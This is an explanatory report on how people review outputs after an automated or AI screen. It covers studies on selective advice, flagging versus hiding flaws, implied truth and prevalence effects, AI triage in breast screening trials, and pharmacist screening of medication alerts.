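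All the advice in this experiment was sound, so participants did better by accepting more of it. A real screen would let some bad advice through, and people would be more willing to accept that too. The confident participants were ordinary people who thought highly of their own skills, so the results may not carry over to doctors. Wolczynski and colleagues warn that people may see a system as failing or incompetent if it withholds advice without explanation, but they tested only a system that explained why it did so.

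Another design prevents a missing prediction from affecting the current decision. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) asked 1,096 participants to estimate the risk that criminal defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. Participants first committed to an estimate. The system then showed its estimate only if it predicted that doing so would improve theirs. If nothing appeared, the first estimate stood.

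| Advice after the first answer | Accuracy score (maximum 1) | False alarms | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 53% | 36% |
| Always | 0.770 | 38% | 42% |
| At random times | 0.755 | 39% | 44% |
| When the system expected it to help | 0.781 | 23% | 51% |
| When it was in fact more accurate | 0.825 | 20% | 38% |

Selective advice gave better scores than constant advice, but only when the system chose the cases well, since advice at random times did worse. Selective advice also produced the most missed violations, even though people could not change an answer in response to silence. The system in the last row knew the outcomes, so it never misjudged whose estimate was more accurate. It led to far fewer misses, which suggests that the extra misses came largely from poor choices about when to advise.

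People also followed the advice more readily when it was rare, which Noti and Chen call a "scarcity effect". When selective advice differed from their own answer, they adopted the system's exact estimate in 74% of cases, compared with 31% under constant advice.

Committing first takes time, because the judge has to work through every case before getting help. In the anticoagulant example, the doctor would have to choose a dose before seeing the AI's draft, and would lose much of the time the draft was supposed to save.

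## What happens when the screen marks problems instead of hiding them?

When a screen marks problems, the person making the final decision may catch flaws they would have overlooked, and can overrule the screen when it is wrong. But they may also accept wrong findings, or check less carefully where the screen has found nothing.

### The same video ads with and without marks

*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Anoki reviews the video ads that its software makes from online product listings. Each 15-second ad has four or five AI-generated scenes, which often get the product slightly wrong, for example by adding a pocket to a pair of trousers. An AI screener compares each scene with the product's catalogue photos and lists any differences. Reviewers must accept or reject each one, and they can add other problems they notice.

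Five employees reviewed 120 ads this way, and two reviewers later judged 60 of those ads with the findings hidden. The majority of an ad's reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes when the findings were on screen, compared with an average of 26% for the two reviewers who worked without them. One of those two had also taken part in the first round two weeks earlier, and marked 57% of scenes with findings and 19% without, even though remembering the findings should have narrowed the gap.

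Reviews with findings took longer, a median of 4.1 minutes compared with 2.9, but the extra time does not seem to explain the difference in the share of scenes marked. In reviews without findings that lasted at least 4.1 minutes, reviewers still marked only 35% of scenes, compared with 65% for the majority with findings on the same ads.

The screen's findings may have helped one reviewer stay attentive. This reviewer saw the ads both with and without the findings. Without them, the reviewer marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads and 12% in the last 20, while the median time per ad fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With them, the reviewer marked 61% of scenes in the first 20 ads and 59% in the last 20. The other reviewer's marks stayed steady without findings.

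### Better detection or over-trust?

The extra marks could be real defects that the screener's findings helped people see, or false alarms that people accepted. Agarwaal and colleagues measured the screener's accuracy on 120 scenes from other ads, which people had labelled before the screener existed. It caught 26 of the 29 defective scenes (90%), but it flagged 56 scenes in total, so its positive predictive value was 46%. Yet in the main review, reviewers accepted 75% of its product findings.

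This gap could exist without over-trust, because a larger share of flags is correct when defects are more common. The screener flagged 68% of scenes in the 60 ads, compared with 47% in the labelled test. If its catch rate and false alarm rate were the same in both, about 62% of the scenes in those ads were defective and about 82% of the flags were correct. Reviewers who had the screener's findings would then have marked about the right number of scenes, and reviewers without them would have missed more than half of the defects.

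But if only 24% of the scenes were defective, as in the labelled test, at most about a third of the flags could be correct, and reviewers with findings must have marked many defect-free scenes as wrong.

Agarwaal and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how many of the added marks are right. They cannot use the labels to find out, because the labelers also worked without findings. If people tend to overlook subtle defects, the labels omit some of them and the screener's accuracy is higher than the measured 46%. Researchers could check this by planting known defects in the ads.

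Reviewers rarely agreed on problems that the screener had not flagged. In scenes that several people reviewed with findings on screen, 26 of the 29 unflagged product problems (90%) were marked by only one reviewer, compared with 30 of the 260 flagged ones (12%). Agarwaal and colleagues take this as a sign that unflagged problems are easy to miss. But some of the 26 may have been reviewer mistakes, and accepting a finding copies it into the reviewer's answer, so reviewers can agree on a flagged problem without looking closely.

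Reviewers rejected 153 of the 187 findings about mispronounced words. Among product findings, they accepted 90% of those about garbled text, which anyone can check by looking, and 61% of those about shape, colour, logos or markings.

Trusting the screen too much would have serious consequences here, because the company's rules reject an ad if even one scene shows the wrong product. Based on the reviewers' marks, this rule alone would reject 117 of the 120 ads. The figures come from a small commercial study in which the company's reviewers judged its own ads for 20 products.

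### What people infer from a missing mark

Marking some outputs can also change how people judge the unmarked ones. The *implied truth effect* is the tendency to find unlabelled claims more believable when other claims carry warnings. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues tested this with real and fabricated news headlines.

In one study, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried a small notice that fact-checkers disputed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the notice lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. The same participants' average rating of false headlines without the notice was 0.229, a statistically significant but tiny increase from 0.220.

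In the second study, researchers put a large red "FALSE" stamp on some headlines and asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. They told participants that fact-checkers had examined only 75% of the headlines, so an unstamped headline might be unchecked. The effect still appeared and was larger than in the first study.

| Headline | No stamps used | "FALSE" on 12 of 16 false headlines |
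|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% would share |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% would share | 36.2% would share |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% would share | 44.5% would share |

Across all the false headlines, the stamps still reduced the average share of people willing to pass one on, from 29.8% to about 21%. If both effects stayed the same size, stamping fewer than about a third of the false headlines would have raised that average instead. But the effects might change, because people may infer less from a missing stamp when stamps are rare.

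Pennycook and colleagues show mathematically that trusting unlabelled headlines more can be rational. In the second study, half of all the headlines were false, but only 4 of the 20 unlabelled ones were. A doctor can reason the same way about orders that a good screen lets through unmarked. In the earlier example, 10% of the 100 drafted orders are flawed, but only 2.5% of those the screen does not stop or mark.

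People who overestimate how many flaws the screen catches will trust unmarked outputs too much. If the screen in that example caught only 20% of flawed orders, with the same 12 false alarms, 9.3% of the unmarked orders would be flawed. A doctor who thought it caught 80% would underestimate that risk almost fourfold.

Pennycook and colleagues also tested a remedy: stamping 12 of the 16 true headlines "TRUE" as well. People then no longer took a missing stamp as a sign of verification, and they were slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines than when no stamps were used. This remedy fits a screen that checks only some outputs, since it separates "checked and passed" from "not checked". However, the "TRUE" stamps in the study were always right, whereas a real screen would also stamp every bad output it wrongly passed. The stamp could make people trust those outputs more, since people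 in the study were more willing to share true headlines with the stamp (46.0%) than the same headlines when no stamps were used (40.9%).

Later research found a similar effect with labels on AI-generated images. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, surveyed 1,354 people about news posts with pictures. Labels made people less likely to believe false claims with labelled AI images, but more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. Labels also made people more hesitant about true claims with labelled AI images. This is not a direct replication, because the labels described where an image came from, not whether the claim was true, so a person who treats "not AI-made" as "true" makes an additional mistake.

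The surrounding items also affect how people judge labelled content. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Telling participants that AI had written a profile lowered trust only when they believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles.

The direct benefit of warnings seems more reliable. *Warning labels from fact checkers work—even if you don't trust them* (2024) reports a study by Cameron Martel and David Rand in which labels reduced belief in misinformation even among people who doubted the fact-checkers.

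All of these experiments tested members of the public on news or online profiles. A professional who is accountable for each decision may infer less from a missing mark. An operator can also require reviewers to give an answer on every item, as Anoki does. In 60 of the 88 Anoki reviews in which someone reported a script problem, the screener had found no fault, so reviewers would not have reached the question about the script if they had skipped it whenever the screener found none.

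### When the mark is wrong

Planting errors tests more directly whether people notice a screener's mistakes. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The participants then saw an AI's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each and could revise their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones at least two points away from the original. They warned participants that the AI could be wrong but didn't tell them about the planted errors.

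On average, the experts disagreed with the 26 planted errors 44% of the time and with correct AI scores 10% of the time. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. Dong and colleagues used only errors that a viewer could verify from the video, so experts might catch fewer in ordinary use.

The experts revised only 21% of their scores after seeing a planted error, and 17% after seeing a correct AI score. Committing to a score first may have protected them from the planted errors, but it may also have kept them from using good advice.

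Where the AI's scores were unaltered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. However, the researcher who set the reference scores had seen the AI's comments. Measured against the experts' original scores, the improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points. Nobody rescored the videos without AI, so a second look alone might explain some of the improvement. The AI did catch at least one mistake that all 12 experts had missed, in a biology video that placed DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division.

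How a screener presents its finding can matter a great deal when the finding is wrong. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users report illegal content and explain why it is illegal. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) gave 450 people in Germany a simulated social media feed containing two illegal posts and had them choose the legal provision that each post violated.

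A third of the participants worked without AI. Another third saw one suggested provision, already highlighted, with a short explanation. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected. In both AI groups, the help was correct for one illegal post and deliberately wrong for the other.

| Type of AI help | Correct choices when the AI was right | Correct choices when the AI was wrong | Median time when the AI was right |
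|---|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with an explanation | 86.7% | 46.0% | 204 seconds |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% | 236 seconds |

The difference when the AI was right could be due to chance. If the figures are accurate, a single suggestion gives better results only when the AI is wrong less than about 14% of the time.

Plausible errors did the most harm. An example is suggesting the law against incitement to crime for a post that violated the law against incitement to hatred. People were better at rejecting laws that had nothing to do with the post. The arguments for and against helped most with the plausible errors, which is encouraging because those are the errors a good screener is likely to make. But the arguments did not improve the reasons participants wrote for their reports.

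The arguments may not fully explain why people did better. In the wrong cases, the researchers gave the incorrect provision stronger supporting arguments and often gave the alternatives weak or placeholder ones. Part of the improvement may have come from the interface not selecting an answer in advance. The experiment changed both features at once, so it cannot separate their effects.

### Marks that the judge can check

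Marks that included evidence had clearer benefits in a court study. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, a court can issue a default judgment for the other side. The Superior Court of Los Angeles reviews up to 30,000 requests for such judgments in debt collection cases each year, and its staff spend about four minutes on each. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted the request and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented a judgment altogether, such as a debt too old to collect.

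The researchers built an AI tool that checks whether a case meets the legal requirements for a judgment. For each requirement, it searches the case files for relevant pages and picks out quotations and tables. Software then discards any quotation or table it cannot find in the original files. The tool uses what remains to mark the requirement as satisfied or not, explain why, and link to the highlighted passages.

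In a controlled study, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with or without the tool. The tool raised their average accuracy on each requirement by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, and reduced their review time by 25.9%. Much of the improvement in accuracy came from fewer wrongful rejections. For the requirement about the date of the last payment, for example, 57% of the students' rejections were correct with the tool, compared with 41% without it. The study included too few defective cases to draw firm conclusions about the tool's effect on the students' catch rate.

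Students with the tool caught most of its mistakes, but they also accepted some that students without it avoided. The tool was more accurate than students without it on all seven requirements, so following it was usually a good choice. Students with the tool were more accurate than the tool alone on six of the seven, by 1 to 3 points, though these differences could be due to chance.

Time savings were largest, at 30% to 34%, on four requirements that involved searching many pages for a specific fact. A reader may need minutes to find the date of a last payment but only seconds to check a highlighted sentence. Tracing who had owned the debt required more reasoning, and the saving was only 18%, which could be due to chance. The tool also gave a verdict on every requirement, so the students never had to guess what a missing mark meant.

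The explanations in the study of illegal posts gave people no such quick way to check the AI's judgement. A person without legal training cannot easily tell whether an argument about incitement is sound, however clearly the AI writes it. It is also hard to check a screener's claim that a watch strap is the wrong colour when the lighting differs between the video and the catalogue photo.

The court tool was also more accurate than the video screener. It was right about 93% of the time on its own, while the screener agreed with the test labels on 73% of scenes. Worledge and colleagues did not test a version without quotations, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the evidence and how much from better recommendations. The students were also new to the task and had up to ten minutes per case, more than twice what court staff spend. With less time, people might open fewer links and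 simply accept the tool's verdict.

For the anticoagulant order, these findings support a warning that shows the latest kidney result, its date and the dosing rule beside the proposed dose. The doctor could then check the warning without searching the record. If the screen raises no warning, it could list what it compared, so that the doctor does not assume it also checked for something else, such as a recent fall.

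## Do people miss more errors when the screen has made them rare?

A good screen leaves few errors for the person making the final decision to find, and people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. Most of the evidence comes from people searching images, such as luggage X-rays and mammograms.

### Why people miss rare targets

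*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes an experiment in which volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage X-rays. They missed a larger share of the tools when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did, and they also raised fewer false alarms.

One proposed cause is a shift in the decision criterion, the amount of evidence a person needs before reporting a target. Suppose a faint shadow is five times as common on scans with cancer as on healthy ones. If half of all scans show cancer, a scan with the shadow has an 83% chance of showing cancer. If only 1% of all scans do, the chance is 5%. A radiologist who reports a scan only when cancer is more likely than not would report the one with the shadow in the first case and dismiss it in the second. This keeps the total number of mistakes low, but it is a poor policy when a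 missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary follow-up.

The other proposed cause is that people stop searching sooner. After hundreds of images without a target, more searching seems pointless, and a person may move on before looking where the target is.

Adding reviewers may not help, because rarity affects all of them in the same way. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When students knew that 10% of the cells were cancerous, they missed 51% of the cancerous cells on average. Majority votes of seven students missed even more, since a majority vote tends to magnify errors that most voters make.

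### Cancers missed in a working clinic

Radiologists show the same pattern. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes a study that added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the routine work of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. The cases were spread over nine months, so the share of scans with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. No radiologist reported recognising an inserted case while reading. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the scans showed cancer.

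The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. They raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy scans in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six laboratory readers, and seven were found by all six.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and their answers would not affect a patient. They may have reported doubtful cases more readily because a false alarm would not send a healthy woman for more tests. Evans and colleagues could not remove this difference, because radiologists would notice if a tenth of their ordinary patients had cancer, and a laboratory test at 1% prevalence would require them to read thousands of healthy scans.

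Wolfe suggests that the rarity of cancer may cause about half of the misses in breast screening. Most of the remedies Wolfe's team tried in the laboratory failed, but a short burst of practice with many targets and full feedback seemed to help. Epping and colleagues found something similar on a platform where people label medical images. Of the cells that needed labels, 20% were cancerous, and people missed fewer of these when half of the practice images mixed into their work showed cancerous cells than when 20% did. Planted test items, which a later section covers, can help in a similar way.

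### Can rarity cancel out the benefit of a screen?

Suppose half of an AI system's 1,000 outputs are flawed, and a judge misses 12% of the flawed ones, as the radiologists did in the laboratory. Without a screen, 60 flawed outputs get through. If a screen passed every sound output and removed enough flawed ones that they made up only 1% of what remained, the judge would see about 505 outputs, 5 of them flawed. Even if the judge then missed 30% of the flawed outputs, only one or two would get through.

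To make flaws that rare, the screen has to remove 99% of them, so fewer flaws get through overall even if reviewers miss the remaining ones at two and a half times the rate. A weaker screen removes fewer flaws, but it also changes their prevalence less. Rarity is therefore more likely to reduce a screen's benefit than to reverse it. An operator who tests reviewers on a set where half the items are flawed may still overestimate what share of flaws they will catch at work.

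Trust in the screen can do more damage, because people who overestimate a weak screen may check the remaining outputs so much less carefully that the screen fails the break-even condition described earlier.

### Relaxing because someone has already checked

*Social loafing* means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested whether this happens when people check a robot's work. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone. The others saw red marks where a robot had supposedly found defects, and had to correct its mistakes. The robot marked every defect on the first 240 boards, then missed five defects on the last 80.

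Students who checked boards after the robot found 3.3 of those five defects on average, while those working alone found 4.2. Both groups spent about as long on each board and uncovered about as much of it. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the first group kept looking but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, an operator cannot detect the problem by timing reviewers.

The experiment cannot fully separate trust from the prevalence effect. Students who followed the robot had gone through 240 boards without seeing an unmarked defect, so the defects they needed to find were also rarer for them. A screened pipeline has both problems, because a screen that people come to trust also makes flaws rare.

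A follow-up experiment found less harm. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched noisy images for the letter E, either alone or as one of two inspectors. Some second inspectors saw marks supposedly made by a very reliable partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference from first inspectors was statistically significant. When the marks stopped in the last part of the experiment, second inspectors found 3.1 of nine targets and people working alone found 3.2. A first and a second inspector combined found an average of 6.1, so the second check was still useful.

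Cymek found no sign of loafing when second inspectors could not see the first inspector's marks. Pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for people working alone. Cymek also describes an earlier document-checking experiment in which the second checker spent less time and missed more errors when the first checker was highly reliable, but not when the first checker was less reliable. People seem to adjust their effort to the quality of the earlier check, which is reasonable as long as that check works.

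Hospitals often require two nurses to check a drug dose. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites observations in which nurses carried out over 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

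Independent second checks have worked better in breast screening. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports on 99,013 mammograms, each read by two radiologists who did not see each other's verdicts. The first readers found 616 cancers, and the second readers found another 82. The second readings also led to the recall of 612 more women for tests. Of these women, 13% had cancer, compared with 21% of those the first readers recalled.

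### AI triage in German breast screening

Breast screening also shows how radiologists handle scans that an AI has already sorted. In Germany, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either sees something suspicious, the two discuss the case with a senior colleague and decide whether to recall her. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 sites. Radiologists could choose for each scan whether to use software with AI support.

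The AI tagged 56.7% of the examinations as normal, and the tags appeared in the radiologists' worklist before they read the scans. The software also had a "safety net" for the scans the AI rated most suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of these to be clear, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the software. The safety-net alert appeared 2,233 times in this group, and radiologists accepted it 1,077 times. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all cancers found in the group. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Only longer follow-up can show how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts pointed to cancers.

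With the safety net, the radiologist completes a first reading before seeing any warning from the AI. The radiologist may still relax, knowing that an alert will follow, but the first inspectors in Cymek's experiment showed no sign of relaxing, even though they knew someone would check their work.

The normal tag carries more risk because it comes first. Radiologists using the software spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged as normal and 30 seconds on scans with neither a tag nor a safety-net warning. This might be a sensible use of time, since radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 scans tagged as normal, or about one in 5,800, compared with one in 70 among the rest. The table compares how the two groups handled the tagged scans.

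| Scans tagged as normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scans | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent for discussion | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Women recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found per 100,000 scans | 13 | 23 |

Radiologists in the AI group were as willing to question a tagged scan as those in the control group, so they did not automatically clear these scans. They found fewer cancers in the tagged scans, perhaps because they read them less carefully. However, the rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, and the two groups' scans may have differed in other ways.

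### The reading-behaviour bias

The groups differed because radiologists could see the tag before choosing their software. Some read the scans tagged as normal with the AI software, then switched to their usual program for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues call this the "reading behavior bias". The radiologists switched because the AI software could not zoom in on all four images at once until partway through the study, and because discussing a suspicious scan was easier if everyone had used the same program.

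As a result, the AI group received more of the easy scans. The AI had tagged 59.4% of the AI group's scans as normal, compared with 53.3% of the control group's. The raw detection rates were 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without. Comparing these rates directly would understate the AI's benefit, because the control group had more cancers to find.

To correct for this, the researchers gave the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to be in either group, given the AI's tag and the pair of radiologists. The adjusted rates were 6.7 and 5.7 per 1,000, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval, 5.7% to 30.8%), with no significant change in recalls. The correction seems reasonable, but it depends on the tag and the pair of radiologists accounting for every important difference between the groups.

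The switching also weakened the safety net, because radiologists reading scans in the control group could not see the AI's alerts. The AI rated 3,140 of those scans as suspicious enough for an alert.

Eisemann and colleagues used the same method to estimate what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and 15% fewer women would have been recalled. The human check on these scans therefore added very little, at least for cancers found during screening.

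### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial avoids the reading-behaviour bias because it assigned women to two groups at random. In one group, two readers examined each mammogram, as usual. In the other, an AI marked suspicious areas and gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, radiologists had 44% less reading work in the AI group and found 29% more cancers.

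The trial's main measure was *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. It used this measure because some small cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers does not prove that radiologists missed fewer dangerous ones. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results for 105,915 women.

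| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers, 82 compared with 93, could be due to chance, but the trial shows that the rate with AI was unlikely to be more than 18% higher than without it. The increase in the share of cancers caught was statistically significant.

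If radiologists had become very careless with the low-risk scans, which no longer had a second reader, interval cancers should have increased. The trial found no such increase, but better detection in the other scans could have hidden some carelessness. The trial also cannot show how much of the benefit came from sorting the scans and how much from marking them. A larger trial is under way in England. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports plans to include nearly 700,000 women over three years.

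### How scans differ from AI outputs

In these studies, the AI sorts patients' scans rather than its own work. A flawed AI draft may contain an error that an AI screener is also prone to make, whereas a tumour arises independently of the AI's mistakes. Flawed drafts can also be fluent and persuasive, so they may be harder to catch than their rarity alone would suggest.

Triage can also make targets more common among the cases that people still read. In the simulation by Bernstein and colleagues, 0.76% of all mammograms showed cancer, compared with 2.2% of those left for radiologists after the AI cleared the low-risk scans at the higher cut-off. The researchers expect that radiologists might find more cancers in this set, but might also recall more healthy women. A screen that blocks bad drafts instead makes errors rarer among the drafts that reach the judge. The closest match in PRAIM is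 the set of scans tagged as normal, but it is not yet known how many cancers the radiologists missed in that set.

The timing of PRAIM's safety net may be easier to transfer. In the anticoagulant example, the program could wait to show the kidney warning until the doctor is about to sign the order. The doctor would still see flawed drafts as often as the AI produced them, so the screen would not make errors rarer. But by then the doctor would have read the excessive dose and perhaps settled on it, and the radiologists in PRAIM rejected about half of the alerts they saw.

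## What happens when human specialists do the screening?

Human specialists notice context that rules and AI screeners overlook, but they can check only so many items in a day. Figures from hospital pharmacists who screen medication alerts, and from security firms that check software flaws reported by AI models, show how much this matters.

### Alert fatigue

Hospital ordering software often warns doctors about possible problems while they write a prescription, and doctors dismiss most of the warnings. Jeong and colleagues cite earlier studies that found override rates of 73% for South Korea's national drug-checking system in large hospitals and 62% to 95% in other countries. *Development and assessment of PharmaCheck* (Skalafouris, Reny and colleagues, 2022) cites a similar range of 60% to 90%. Both papers attribute much of this to *alert fatigue*, in which people who have seen many alerts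 that don't matter stop giving each new one their full attention.

Overriding an alert can be correct. If only one alert in five calls for action, a doctor who reads every alert carefully will still override 80% of them. But a doctor who expects irrelevant alerts may dismiss an important one unread. An override rate alone cannot show whether the doctor is reading the alerts, but in either case the doctor would be better off if someone else removed the irrelevant ones first.

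### Pharmacists who screen the alerts

Geneva University Hospitals tried this with a program called PharmaCheck, which Skalafouris and colleagues evaluated over seven months in 2020. The hospital's ordering software already warned doctors as they prescribed. Three clinical pharmacists also reviewed patients' medication on the general medicine wards, but they reached only about 45 patients a week, roughly a fifth of those admitted.

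Twice every working day, PharmaCheck searched the records of all patients in the department for 20 risky situations. One rule, which flagged patients taking certain anticoagulants despite failing kidneys, covered the mistake in the anticoagulant example. The alerts went to a pharmacist instead of the doctor. The pharmacist opened the patient's record, followed a decision chart for that situation and, if a change seemed necessary, phoned the doctor or raised it on the ward round. Here the alerts are the outputs, the pharmacist is the screener and the doctor makes the final decision.

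Over 132 days, PharmaCheck checked the records of 5,466 patients and raised 447 alerts. The pharmacists contacted a doctor about 90 of them (20.1%). In 63 of those 90 cases (70%), the doctor changed the patient's care within 24 hours. The paper reports 71%, apparently because it sometimes counts 64 cases. Extra monitoring counted as a change, so the number of altered prescriptions was probably lower.

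Doctors made a change after 14% of all the alerts (63 of 447) and after 70% of those that a pharmacist passed on (63 of 90). The alerts' positive predictive value of 20.1% should not be compared with the 71% figure, because they measure different things. The 20.1% is the share of alerts that pharmacists considered worth raising, while the 71% is the share of pharmacists' suggestions that doctors followed.

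Even the 14% is a hypothetical estimate of what would happen without pharmacists, because no group of doctors received PharmaCheck's alerts directly. It would hold only if doctors picked out the same 63 cases from the full 447, an assumption Skalafouris and colleagues call optimistic. If doctors had instead overridden 73% of the alerts regardless of content, they would have made only about 17 of the 63 changes. But they might also have acted on some of the 357 alerts that the pharmacists dismissed.

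The doctors' agreement is also an imperfect measure of whether the pharmacists were right, because a phone call from a colleague is harder to ignore than a pop-up. When doctors declined a suggestion, it was usually because they thought the drug's benefit outweighed its risk (23 of 27 cases). Skalafouris and colleagues acknowledge that pharmacists find it hard to weigh that benefit over the phone. In earlier studies, doctors accepted more suggestions from pharmacists on the ward.

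### What the pharmacists' time bought

PharmaCheck raised an average of 3.4 new alerts a day. The pharmacists estimated that they spent one to three hours a day on these and on repeats of older alerts, though nobody timed the work. At that rate, each change in a patient's care took two to six hours of a pharmacist's time.

PharmaCheck went through about 200 patient records a day. Reviewing that many by hand would have required 13 pharmacists, based on an earlier study, cited by Skalafouris and colleagues, which found that one pharmacist can review the medication of about 15 patients a day. But PharmaCheck looked for only 20 types of problem, while a full review can find any problem with a patient's drugs.

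The study did not measure how much harm the changes prevented, so it is unclear whether the hours were well spent. It also did not measure how many risky prescriptions PharmaCheck missed, because that would have required manually reviewing patients' charts. The researchers expect few misses for rules that rely on laboratory values and drug codes, which the hospital's records store in a standard form.

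PharmaCheck could catch some problems that a warning at the time of prescribing cannot. An anticoagulant dose that was right on Monday may be dangerous by Thursday if the patient's kidneys have failed. A doctor who does not reopen the order will see no pop-up, but PharmaCheck would find the new kidney result at its next search. However, the program did not run at weekends, and a patient could be harmed before the pharmacist reached the alert.

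### A few rules caused much of the work

The rules varied widely in how useful their alerts were, as the table shows for seven of the 20.

| Situation | Alerts | Pharmacist contacted doctor | Doctor made a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two anticoagulants at once | 38 | 20 | 17 |
| Direct oral anticoagulant, failing kidneys | 64 | 25 | 16 |
| Metformin (a diabetes drug), failing kidneys | 20 | 9 | 8 |
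| Anticholinergic drug, condition such as dementia | 66 | 1 | 1 |
| Drug that makes seizures likelier, epilepsy | 51 | 1 | 0 |
| Two drugs that raise serotonin | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Drug that lowers blood sugar, low blood sugar | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The last four rules produced 180 alerts, 40% of the total, and led to one change. Without them, the pharmacists would have contacted a doctor for a third of the alerts instead of a fifth. This comparison relies on hindsight and few cases, and a rule that produced nothing useful in seven months could still catch a serious error later.

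The epilepsy rule failed because it searched the admission notes for the word "epilepsy", so a note that ruled out epilepsy also triggered the alert. The serotonin rule could not account for low doses or for patients who had tolerated both drugs for years.

The kidney rules did better, partly because their alerts gave staff new information. PharmaCheck calculated kidney function using the lower of the patient's actual and ideal body weight, while the hospital's record system displayed only an estimate from a different formula. A doctor could therefore see an acceptable number in the record and miss the problem. By contrast, ward staff already knew about every case of low blood sugar that PharmaCheck found.

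Skalafouris and colleagues suggest using such results to decide who should receive each alert. If doctors would act on a large share of a rule's alerts, as with the rule for two anticoagulants at once, the software could warn them directly. If a rule produces many false alarms but also catches real problems, pharmacists could check the patient's record first.

### The Korean system at three hospitals

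Jeong and colleagues' screen for anticoagulant orders also sends its alerts to pharmacists. At the hospital where the researchers developed it (hospital A), pharmacists already review every medication order, so the alerts show them where to look, whereas PharmaCheck gave pharmacists new patients to examine. The researchers then tested the finished program at two other hospitals without retraining it.

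| Test | Orders reviewed | Orders that raised an alert | Orders that needed intervention | Share of alerts that needed intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 466 | 18.9% | 2.6% | 13.6% |
| Hospital B | 966 | 32.1% | 8.5% | 26.5% |
| Hospital C, first test | 417 | 28.1% | 5.3% | 18.8% |
| Hospital C, second test | 31 | 22.6% | 12.9% | 57.1% |

The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that needed intervention, was higher where more orders were flawed. This is expected, because false alerts make up a larger share of all alerts when flaws are rare. The 57.1% is based on only seven alerts. Across all four tests combined, the program flagged 28% of the orders and missed none of the 120 that needed intervention. Jeong and colleagues advise caution about the lack of misses because the tests covered only a few days at each hospital.

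If the program really misses so little, pharmacists could read just over a quarter of the orders and find nearly all the errors. They would still have plenty to read, since Hospital B had 310 alerts in five days, or 62 a day, for a single class of drugs.

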